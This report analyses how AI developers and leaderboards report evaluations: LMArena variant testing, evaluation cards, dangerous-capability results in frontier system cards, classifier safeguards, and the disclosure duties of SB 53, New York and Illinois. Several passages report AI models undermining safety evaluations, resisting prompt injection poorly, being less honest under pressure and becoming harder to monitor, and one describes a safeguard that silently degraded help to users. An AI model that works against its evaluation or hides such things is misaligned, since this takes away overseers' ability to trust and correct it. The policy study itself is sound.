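Singh and colleagues asked LMArena to publish every variant's score permanently and to cap the number of variants a developer could test at once, for example at three. LMArena adopted neither proposal. Under its May 2025 policy, if more than ten variants had been in private testing at once, it marked the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after the release. It also promised to publish a list of retired models and all the votes behind the leaderboard.

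Under Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, every model that was tested anonymously has a preliminary score until enough new votes arrive. A developer that wants a score on the leaderboard before public release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model, and Arena removes the model if the released one differs. A later version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules and still lets developers test several variants privately.

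The new rules deal fairly well with lucky scores and switched models, but readers now learn less about how many variants a developer tried. Under the 2025 policy, a provisional mark meant the developer had tested more than ten variants. The preliminary mark now applies whether the developer tested one variant or 50.

### Evaluation Cards

A reader who wants to check a developer's score against someone else's often finds that the two tests weren't the same. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, note that developers may use different versions, tools or settings for a test with the same name. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built a public tool to expose such differences. It combines published scores with information about the models and tests, and flags four things:

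- whether the settings needed to repeat the test are missing
- how much of the test's documentation is missing
- whether the score comes from the developer or an outsider
- whether scores for the same model and test conflict

The tool also traces each score to the exact test behind it. In one of the researchers' examples, a score of 99.4% for GPT-5 "on MATH" comes from MATH-500, a version of that test. The tool gives no grades, so readers have to decide how much each gap matters.

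Reuel and colleagues examined about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. They checked each combination of model, test and measure for a few basic settings, including temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and maximum answer length. At least one of these settings was missing for 96.5% of the combinations. For 180 pairs of model and test, both the developer and an outsider had reported results. The outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' entries contained none.

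That contrast may partly reflect how the researchers collected the data. Some of it came from testing software that can record settings automatically, while a developer may have mentioned them only in a footnote that the tool missed. But whatever the reason, the test is just as hard to repeat for a reader who relies on the published figures.

For 98.2% of the pairs of model and test, only one party had reported results, so conflicts could rarely be detected. Where different organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases (51.9%). The threshold doesn't account for chance, and on a test with 30 questions, two extra correct answers raise the score by 6.7 percentage points. The 51.9% figure also doesn't separate cases where the developer's score was higher from those where it was lower, so it isn't evidence that developers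 exaggerate.

The coalition behind the tool has since worked with the UK's AI Security Institute on the problem of missing settings (Ghosh, 2026, *How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible*).

### From voluntary reports to legal duties

A law with a deadline and a fine would probably get most careless developers to publish something. The large share of Hugging Face models without a card is therefore a poor guide to how many developers would break such a law.

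Habits about what to report are more likely to survive. A developer that publishes ability scores without the settings, or safety results only from tests it designed, could do the same in a legally required summary unless the law names what must be in it. Precise questions seem to help even without legal force, since companies revealed much new information when the transparency index asked for it in 2024. But several stopped cooperating a year later, which a legal duty would make harder. Precise questions aren't always enough, as the missing domain names in the EU's training-data summaries show.

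Companies that signed the EU's code of practice scored slightly higher on the 2025 index than those that didn't. This is weak evidence about the effect of rules, because more open companies may have been more willing to sign, and most of the difference came from areas such as usage policies rather than evaluations.

A legal duty to report could make some reports less informative. A developer that now volunteers an unfavorable result might leave it out if its lawyers thought anything beyond the legal minimum could be used against the company in court. Lawyers may already give New York employers similar advice about hiring audits.

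The incentives also differ between a leaderboard and a safety report. On a leaderboard, a developer benefits from trying many variants and publishing the highest score. In a test of whether a model could help someone make a weapon, a low score is reassuring, and a developer can get one by making only a few half-hearted attempts. Arena's voters keep testing a model after its release, so an inflated score tends to come down, but dangerous abilities rarely get such a public retest.

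## How frontier system cards report dangerous-capability tests

A dangerous-capability test evaluates whether a model could help someone cause serious harm, for example by building a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended computer network. Frontier developers publish results from these tests in their system cards and use them to explain why they consider a model safe to release.

### What the tests are meant to settle

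Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each have a written policy that describes the model abilities they would consider dangerous. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) aims to identify the levels of ability at which a model could pose severe risk without extra safeguards. OpenAI calls its upper levels High and Critical. Anthropic has two levels for biological and chemical weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A CB-1 model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known weapon. A CB-2 model could replace one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

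Developers can't have volunteers make a weapon with a model's help, so they give the model narrower tasks, such as working out why a laboratory procedure failed, and infer from the results how much it could help a weapon-maker. A model that fails at tasks any weapon-maker would have to manage probably can't help much. A pass is harder to interpret, because a model may answer such questions well and still be unable to guide a beginner through months of laboratory work.

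How much a low score should reassure readers depends on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and effort that testers use to draw out a model's full ability. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its model is dangerous, and a harmless model would score low 90% of the time. With good elicitation, a dangerous model would score low only 5% of the time, so a low score cuts the chance of danger to about 2%. With poor elicitation, a dangerous model would score low half the time, so a low score cuts the chance only to about 19%.

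Differences in elicitation can change a model's score substantially. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow the model several attempts and got about 0.72. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 when Anthropic tested it on a set of AI research tasks, but METR had earlier got 0.51 from the same model on those tasks. Anthropic cautioned that the two scores were not directly comparable.

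Readers can't easily correct for the number of attempts. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives results for two OpenAI models on a test in which they had to work out what a program does without its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks on the first attempt and 68.7% within four. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, Sol would have solved 96% within four, so it seems to have been unable to solve some tasks however often it tried. The newer GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% on the first attempt and 99.2% within four.

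### The STREAM standard

In 2025 a group led by Tegan McCaslin proposed STREAM (Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports), a checklist for reporting these tests. The group consulted experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The first version has 28 items in six groups. It covers only chemistry and biology benchmarks, so it leaves out red-teaming and trials that measure how much a model helps human volunteers.

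| Group | Example of what a system card should state |
|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | Which results would point to a dangerous ability or rule it out |
| Test construction and grading | The number of questions, their format and how they are marked |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards active and the techniques used |
| Performance | The average or best score, the number of runs and the margin of error |
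| Baseline | How human experts did, or why that comparison is unsuitable |
| Interpretation | What evidence would overturn the conclusion |

Some checklist items are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic marking, so at most 23 apply to any one test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the checklist to three system cards from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For 16 of the 23 items, at least one card gave at least part of the information, and for eight of those, at least one card gave all of it.

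Reporting on any single test was much worse. In the o3 card, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable items for a test about laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google at most 5 of 19. The developers also reported different details. All three used a version of the same virology test, but Google gave confidence intervals without human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse.

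Seven items were missing from all three cards, including an example question, a full description of the elicitation and a statement of what concrete result would overturn the developer's conclusion.

The developers had not seen STREAM when they wrote these cards, so they can't be blamed for failing to follow it. McCaslin helped to grade the cards against a standard whose development she had led, although two people graded most of the tests independently and the companies could object before publication. The count also treats all omissions as equal, even though a missing example question matters less than a missing margin of error when the two models being compared have similar scores.

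Security concerns can justify omitting an example question, though Reed and colleagues think a developer could usually publish one with the sensitive parts removed. It is harder to justify omitting which result would change the conclusion, since stating the score that would count as dangerous doesn't help anyone make a weapon. But the developers may not have known what that score was. Any cut-off will be somewhat arbitrary if nobody can say how a benchmark score translates into real-world danger.

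These three cards were still among the most detailed of their time. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, compared eight developers' documents from 2025. Meta wrote that it had tested whether Llama 4 could help people plan chemical and biological attacks, but gave no details of its methods. The institute found no mention of such tests for models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba.

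### One virology test in two formats

The virology test in all three cards is the Virology Capabilities Test, made by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. It measures how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory protocols. OpenAI used a multiple-choice format with one correct answer per question. Both o3 and its predecessor, o1, scored 59%, so a reader would conclude that o3 was no better at virology.

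SecureBio later tested the two models in its recommended format, which requires the model to identify every correct answer. This time o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

A simplified example shows why the harder format can separate two models more clearly. Suppose each question has five statements and a model gets credit only if it judges all five correctly. A model that judges 85% of statements correctly will get about 44% of questions right (0.85^5), and one that judges 81% correctly will get about 35%, so the gap between them grows from four points to nine.

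Reed and colleagues suggest that scores on the easier format may have reached a ceiling, so a better model could not score higher. A ceiling of 59% would be surprisingly low, and the tie could also be partly due to chance, since each score on a 300-question test has a typical error of nearly three points. OpenAI had also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, so the format may not account for the whole difference.

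SecureBio published its recommendation after the o3 card came out, so OpenAI could not have followed it. OpenAI also stated which format it had used. For the protocol test, it replaced multiple choice with open-ended questions and clearly explained the change. The virology example shows how much the choice of format can matter, but it is not evidence that OpenAI chose the format to make o3 look safer.

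The tie would also have been less reassuring next to the right baseline, the average expert score. That average was 22.1%, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Both OpenAI models had scored well above it in SecureBio's tests.

A technical update to a test can change which model scores higher. When Anthropic updated one test to support newer models' settings, Claude Mythos 5's score rose from 0.56 to 0.59 and Claude Opus 5's fell from 0.59 to 0.55. Anthropic published both sets of scores and did not consider the differences meaningful. That judgment seems right, but a developer that published only one set could have presented either model as less capable.

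### Missing human baselines

Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model with earlier Gemini models on six chemistry and biology tests. It scored somewhat higher on all six, but a reader can't tell from this whether it was capable enough to be dangerous. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

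The comparison is somewhat unfair to the human experts. On the virology test, they answered in a harder format, while Gemini only had to pick one answer. Some of Gemini's apparent lead on that test could come from the difference in format.

The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, lists human and expert baselines among the details in Google's card. It may have counted expert-led, open-ended assessments as baselines, or used a looser definition of the term.

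### Whether the results supported the safety claims

By June 2025, outside critics were arguing that the developers' published results didn't support their claims of safety. The critics objected mainly that the developers hadn't explained how the scores supported those claims.

OpenAI wrote that several tests showed its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. On the four biology tests in its card, o3 scored near the top of the scale on one and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI did not explain why it still thought o3 could not yet give novices this help. Google wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't consistently or completely help with the main bottlenecks in making biological weapons, but it did not say what would have led it to conclude otherwise.

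Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its thresholds of concern. It gave thresholds for many tests, but mostly didn't explain what they meant or which tests led to that conclusion. It repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4, which it thought might be dangerous, but a model can be less capable than Opus 4 and still be dangerous.

On cybersecurity, the critics accepted that Google's scores were low enough to suggest its models were safe. An OpenAI model had solved 70% of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles, but OpenAI didn't say what share would have been too high. Anthropic gave no score for one of its key tests, writing only that Opus 4 generally did better than an earlier model, which had already passed two of the test's three parts.

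Some readers replied that high thresholds are defensible because the tests are too short. The tests require little long-term memory or learning on the job, which a real weapons project would need, so a model might beat experts on them and still be of limited practical use. This is a good reason not to treat a high score as proof of danger, but it doesn't excuse the missing explanations, because a developer that relied on this argument could have included it in its system card.

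Another reader reported using Sonnet 4 to find previously unknown software flaws and blamed low cyber scores on poor elicitation. This is only an anecdote, but the published cards included too little detail about elicitation for anyone to refute it.

### When developers began to rely on safeguards

Later in 2025, developers stopped claiming that their best models lacked dangerous biological abilities. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all said that their most powerful models might have them. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, it treated the system as having High biological and chemical capability, although the company said it did "not have definitive evidence" of this.

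This made the biology scores less important to the case for release. A developer now had to show that its safeguards would prevent misuse and that nobody could steal the model. The main safeguard against misuse is a classifier, software that screens conversations and blocks dangerous ones.

The first reports on these safeguards were uneven. OpenAI and Anthropic outlined how their classifiers work and gave reasonable evidence that they were hard to bypass. Google published very little about its classifiers, and xAI mentioned filters without describing them. On theft, OpenAI wrote little of substance and Google claimed only modest protection. Anthropic claimed to resist organised criminals, but its standard did not cover theft by some insiders.

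Assuming that a model is dangerous is more cautious than demanding proof, but it can also lead a developer to report less. Anthropic writes that once it has adequate protections, it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold. A reader who doubts the protections would want that discussion.

### Results with and without safeguards

Testing a model without safeguards shows what someone could do with it after bypassing its protections or stealing it, while testing it with safeguards shows what an ordinary user, or an attacker trying various tricks, can get from the public version. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should publish both results, and found that most had published only one. For example, OpenAI had published both for o1, but Anthropic had published only results without safeguards for Claude 3.5, and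 Google had published only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5.

Bowen and colleagues tested four 2024 models to show what readers lose. They first asked weapons-related chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger a refusal, then rewrote them as openly dangerous requests.

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests the model complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 70–75% | 50% |
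| o1 (OpenAI) | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 45% | Below 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 look equally dangerous when judged only on the chemistry questions. Judging only on compliance makes o1 look much like Gemini 1.5 Pro, although o1 knew far more chemistry and would have been more useful to anyone who stole it. The researchers used the mild questions as a stand-in for a proper test without safeguards because they did not have access to the unprotected models. All four models are long out of date, but the reasoning still applies.

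To test a model without its safeguards, developers often use a "helpful-only" version, which they have trained to assist without refusing. Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 for several biology tests because refusals would have lowered the scores. Even this version occasionally refused or underperformed, though Anthropic doesn't think this significantly affected its conclusions.

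A test result obtained with safeguards on can also go out of date when the developer changes the safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut the model's blocks on biology requests by about 85% to reduce false alarms. The model still blocked requests in riskier fields such as virology. Many of the blocks removed were presumably on harmless questions, but any earlier test of how often the model blocked biology requests no longer described the product.

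Safeguards also do not protect conversations in which they are switched off. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 11 months, across 133 million exchanges with contractors, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic downgraded its own February verdict in the same report. Testing the classifiers on the public product would not have revealed the gap, because they could have worked perfectly there.

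### What the newest cards state

By September 2026, Anthropic was answering several of the STREAM questions fairly well. For three kinds of automated biology test, it reported Mythos 5.1's score and the level at which it considers a result notable.

| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Notable level |
|---|---|---|
| Planning how to obtain a virus, first task | 0.81 | Above 0.80 |
| Planning how to obtain a virus, second task | 0.87 | Above 0.80 |
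| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.58 | 0.221, the experts' average |
| Designing DNA that evades safety screening | Met all five criteria for 1 of 10 viruses | All five criteria for all 10 |

Anthropic concluded that the model may have CB-1 abilities. It also warned that the DNA test was a poor guide to whether a design would work in practice, and said it intended to drop the test from future cards. If a developer announces in advance that it will drop a test, and publishes the last result along with its reason, readers can judge whether an unwelcome score led to the decision.

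The card is less clear about which safeguards were active. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 in one place as having more permissive safeguards than Fable 5.1 and in another as having no safeguards.

Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.1 is not a CB-2 model depends more on judgment. The company cites the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgment and mistakes that only an expert would catch. Biology experts who worked with the model gave it a median score of 2 out of 4 for usefulness, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time. The chemists disagreed more. Two considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it zero.

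In November Anthropic released the next version, Mythos 5.2, and again concluded that it was below CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the decision but asks how much higher the results would have had to be to change it. In one exercise, teams used the model to write research plans, and graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without it. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, was 8.4 days. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Readers can see that the model is improving, but they can't tell whether 30 days or a 6 out of 10 would have changed Anthropic's decision.

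OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this means that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Before releasing the model, OpenAI published an account of how it was assessing Astra against this threshold. As noze notes, OpenAI also states that it measured its highest cyber scores without the safeguards that customers encounter.

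A developer can use those scores both to warn that the model is dangerous and to advertise how capable it is, so one that has already accepted the Critical label has less reason to hold back on elicitation. The incentive to get a low score is strongest just below a threshold, where a higher score would bring extra safeguards or a delay.

OpenAI (2026) keeps a dated list of changes in its system card for Astra. Later in September, it updated some of its tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends) and added Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix, so readers can compare the old and new results. New York employers often make such comparisons impossible by replacing their old hiring audits with new ones.

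Google DeepMind publishes full test results in safety reports and summarises them in model cards, so a reader can check the summary against the longer document, although both come from Google. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers weapons, cybersecurity, AI research and harmful manipulation, along with a more exploratory look at misalignment. Mowshowitz criticised Google for not naming the outside organisations that had tested Gemini 3.

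Google also sets alert thresholds below its danger levels to warn it that a model is getting close. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google disclosed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed an alert threshold for cybersecurity without reaching the danger level. Readers would not have learned this useful information from a plain pass or fail, but critics complained that Google had not published the threshold score.

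### Bad news under a reassuring headline

A developer can publish an unfavourable result and still draw attention away from it. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 with a 319-page system card. Most readers probably relied on the summary or the launch announcement.

Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Simula, a Norwegian research organisation, reviewed the documents but did not test the models. It found that the card disclosed several safety results on which the new model did worse than an older one, but placed them "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". Simula considers this the clearest sign that Anthropic presented the model as better than the evidence showed.

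The most striking regression was in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which found Mythos 5 about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research by working against attempts to evaluate its behaviour. Mythos 5 was also worse at handling conversations about self-harm and at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads.

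Anthropic gave a different impression in its launch announcement, where it reported that its automated assessment had found a "low" level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8. Both findings can be correct, because the assessment covered many kinds of behaviour, including deception and helping users with harmful requests, and an overall score can stay the same while one component gets much worse.

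The sevenfold figure also needs context because Simula's summary doesn't include the underlying rates. It could mean a rise from 1 in 1,000 cases to 7 in 1,000, or from 10% to 70%. A critic can make a regression look larger by quoting only the ratio, just as a developer can make it look smaller with only the overall score.

Simula found regressions in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5 comparable to those in Anthropic's, and similar limits on transparency at OpenAI and Google. It credited Anthropic with giving more information than either company about how its models compared with rivals' and about contamination, meaning the presence of test questions in the training data. However, it found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contamination.

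Simula also objected to a safeguard that made the model less effective on certain advanced tasks without explicitly telling the user. The safeguard applied to requests about developing frontier language models, according to the original passage quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic argued that this would avoid speeding up the people most willing to break its terms of service.

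Anthropic soon revised the safeguard. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has a list of corrections dated June 11, two days after publication. Anthropic says such requests now go to one of its Opus models instead. Outsiders could object to the original safeguard because Anthropic had disclosed it in the card, although the people whose requests triggered it would not have known that they had.

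The summaries of Anthropic's later cards mention more of the bad news. The Mythos 5.1 summary states that the model is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models and slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour. In it, Anthropic also raises its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared when tested without the extra safeguards used in production.

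OpenAI made Astra's Critical cyber rating the first item in its safety overview. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* (Patience, 2026) points out that the system card also documents a real decline in how easily people can monitor the model's reasoning for signs of misalignment. It is hard for a developer to leave a Critical rating out of the headline, because the rating brings new restrictions that customers will notice. A decline in monitorability has no such visible effect, so how prominently a developer reports it is probably a better test of its candour.

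## What frontier AI laws require developers to summarise

Since the start of 2026, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has required the largest frontier developers to publish some of the safety information they used to volunteer in system cards. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that copy most of it and take effect on January 1, 2027. Under all three laws, a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, but it still chooses the tests and how much detail to give.

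### Who SB 53 covers

SB 53 applies to a developer that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large developers have to summarise their risk assessments.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident counts only if the model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

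This definition leaves out much of what developers put in system cards. For example, the Mythos 5 system card reports that the model handles conversations about self-harm worse than an older model, a finding SB 53 doesn't require developers to mention.

### What large developers must publish

A developer that releases a new frontier model, or a "substantially modified version" of an old one, must publish a transparency report by the time of the release. Every frontier developer has to include basic facts such as the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses. A large developer must also summarise:

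- its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model
- the results of those assessments
- the extent of outside evaluators' involvement
- other steps it took under its safety framework

A system card that contains this information counts as a transparency report.

In a separate public document, the safety framework, a large developer describes how it decides whether a model could be dangerous, how it reduces the risk and how it uses outside assessors. The developer writes its own framework but must then follow it. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

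### Redactions, omissions and misleading statements

A developer that redacts trade secrets or security-sensitive material must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

These conditions don't seem to apply to a result the developer never put in the document. Suppose a developer runs eight tests of biological risk, and three suggest that its model is dangerous. If it publishes a table of all eight and blacks out those three, readers will see the gaps and get some explanation. If it summarises only the other five, it has made no redactions to explain.

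The ban on misleading statements might still apply to the second developer. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also can't mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The developer would plainly be making a false statement if it claimed that no test had raised concern, but if it said only that the model scored below human experts on five tests, the statement would be true. The state's Attorney General would then have to persuade a court that omitting the other three tests made it misleading.

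The developer could also rely on an exception for statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. It might argue that it left out the three tests because they were faulty. The exception protects a developer whose reasonable judgment turns out to be wrong, which seems fair in a field where experts disagree about what a score means.

A large developer that breaks these rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can seek. The maximum for one violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to be liable, while the EU's maximum for a missing training-data summary is at least 3%. SB 53 sets no civil penalty for a smaller frontier developer that publishes nothing.

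The Attorney General would first have to learn that the three tests existed. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of serious safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to report a violation. An employee who ran the three tests could therefore report that the company left them out, and might also know why.

### Models that stay inside the company

Under California's SB 53, a developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report until it makes a model available to others. A large developer that uses a model internally must send the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES) a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from that use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Only OES receives these summaries, and the law doesn't give it a right to see the results they are based on.

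A developer that does no risk assessment has nothing to summarise. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that developers have a reason to skip a risk assessment, or do it less rigorously, if a reporting duty depends on it and the law sets no minimum standard for it. SB 53 limits this problem a little, because a developer's framework must describe how it assesses internal risks and the developer must follow that description, though it could describe a very light assessment.

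### What lawmakers removed from the bill

An earlier draft required far more than summaries. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis from July of that year, shows that developers would have had to publish:

- the results of their risk assessments, including those by outside firms they had hired
- how much access outside assessors had before the release, and whether they were independent
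- any limits the developer had placed on the assessors' work or on what they could disclose
- the reasons for releasing a model that posed a catastrophic risk, and the limitations of the assessments behind that decision
- assessments of the risk from internal use

State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, had said in a press release on the California State Senate website that companies would disclose the risk evaluations "in redacted form". Under that version, a developer that withheld a result would generally have had to show readers that something was missing.

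The committee also proposed yearly independent audits, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow, but the bill no longer included them by September. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a second analysis with the same title, says that lawmakers narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. They made the internal-use assessments confidential, added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

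Wiener had reason to compromise because Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed his stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. That bill would have required yearly outside audits. Wiener now considers the veto a mistake, according to the news site Mission Local.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the same four summaries as SB 53, in almost the same words. The main differences are that a developer must describe its framework "in detail", that it needs the state's agreement to send internal-use summaries less often than every three months, and that the state may share those summaries with other government bodies. The maximum penalty rises to $3 million after a first violation.

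New York can also add detail later. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that a new office in the Department of Financial Services will have power to make rules. If that power extends to the summaries, the office could tell developers what to put in them without a new law.

Illinois requires the four summaries too, in a machine-readable format. It is also the first state to require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the penalties match New York's and the audits begin in January 2028.

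Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an auditor checks whether the developer has followed its framework and met its publication duties. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer published, and other material the audit reasonably requires. It could therefore compare a summary with the test results behind it, which SB 53 doesn't enable any outsider to do. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.

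The developer must publish the auditor's report with redactions, plus a high-level summary of the findings. State officials also receive the redacted report. But the act exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from public records requests, so lawmakers may have expected officials to obtain one in some cases.

For the most capable models, developers who sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice send a full model report to the regulator, the AI Office. The report must explain why the developer considers the risks acceptable and what would undermine that reasoning, which developers have often left out of system cards. The developer publishes a summarised version only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Office can therefore check any summary against the full report, much as the FDA can with a medical device, but the public may get no summary.

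| Law or code | What the public sees | What the government sees | What a yearly outside auditor sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The framework and summaries of risk assessments and results | Also confidential summaries on internal use | No audit required |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same, with a more detailed framework | Also confidential summaries on internal use | No audit required |
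| Illinois | The same as in California, plus a summary of the audit and a redacted audit report | Also confidential summaries on internal use | Unredacted documents and other necessary material |
| EU Code of Practice | A summarised model report, if necessary to assess or reduce risk | The full model report | No yearly audit required |

Other states may follow. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies signs of a consensus on making developers publish safety frameworks and cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

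### What the developer still decides

None of the three state laws defines a "substantially modified" model. Instead, the developer must explain in its framework how it decides when a change is large enough to need a new report. Suppose a developer counts a change as substantial only if it increases the model's total training computation by half. Under that rule, a short round of extra training that made the model much better at hacking would not need a new report.

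The laws also set no minimum length for a summary. A developer might write: "We tested the model for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. It stayed below all our thresholds. Two outside groups took part." These three sentences would mention the assessments, their results and the evaluators, while Anthropic used 319 pages for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If the Attorney General argued that the three sentences contained too little to comply, SB 53 would offer little support.

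Developers also choose which tests to run. The California committee's September analysis acknowledges that the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they assess catastrophic risks. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, makes a good case for this approach, calling mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. If a law had named the DNA-design test that Anthropic plans to drop, for example, the company would have to keep running it.

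The opposite worry is that developers will write easy rules for themselves. Gallagher makes this case in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a watchdog group. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a new framework to satisfy it, separate from its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher calls the new document significantly thinner and says it attaches no binding safeguards to its risk levels. If so, an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework, and readers would learn little from the result.

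In February 2026 Anthropic revised its voluntary policy, dropping a promise to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the company couldn't make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he didn't believe Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure.

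Karnofsky's account is unusually direct evidence of the incentive to find reassuring results, though it does not show that anyone acted on that incentive. It also points to a problem with SB 53. The more a framework requires of a developer when a model turns out to be dangerous, the more the developer loses from a high test score. Making the framework legally binding increases that loss, which gives the developer a reason to promise less or test less thoroughly.

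### Disputes over releases in 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it classified as having High cybersecurity capability. Gallagher argues that this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards", but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

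OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" in its defence. It said it had meant these safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to evaluate. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, both concluded that the wording was clear. Under OpenAI's reading, a safeguard that depends on an ability nobody can reliably measure might never apply.

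This dispute raises a question under SB 53 if OpenAI uses the Preparedness Framework to satisfy the law. A large developer that fails to follow its framework can face a penalty even if it misled nobody. The good-faith exception covers statements, so it wouldn't directly excuse such a failure, but a court would first have to decide what the ambiguous wording required. A claim that OpenAI had misled the public would be weaker because OpenAI disclosed the problem, even if few readers would have reached the disclosure on page 29.

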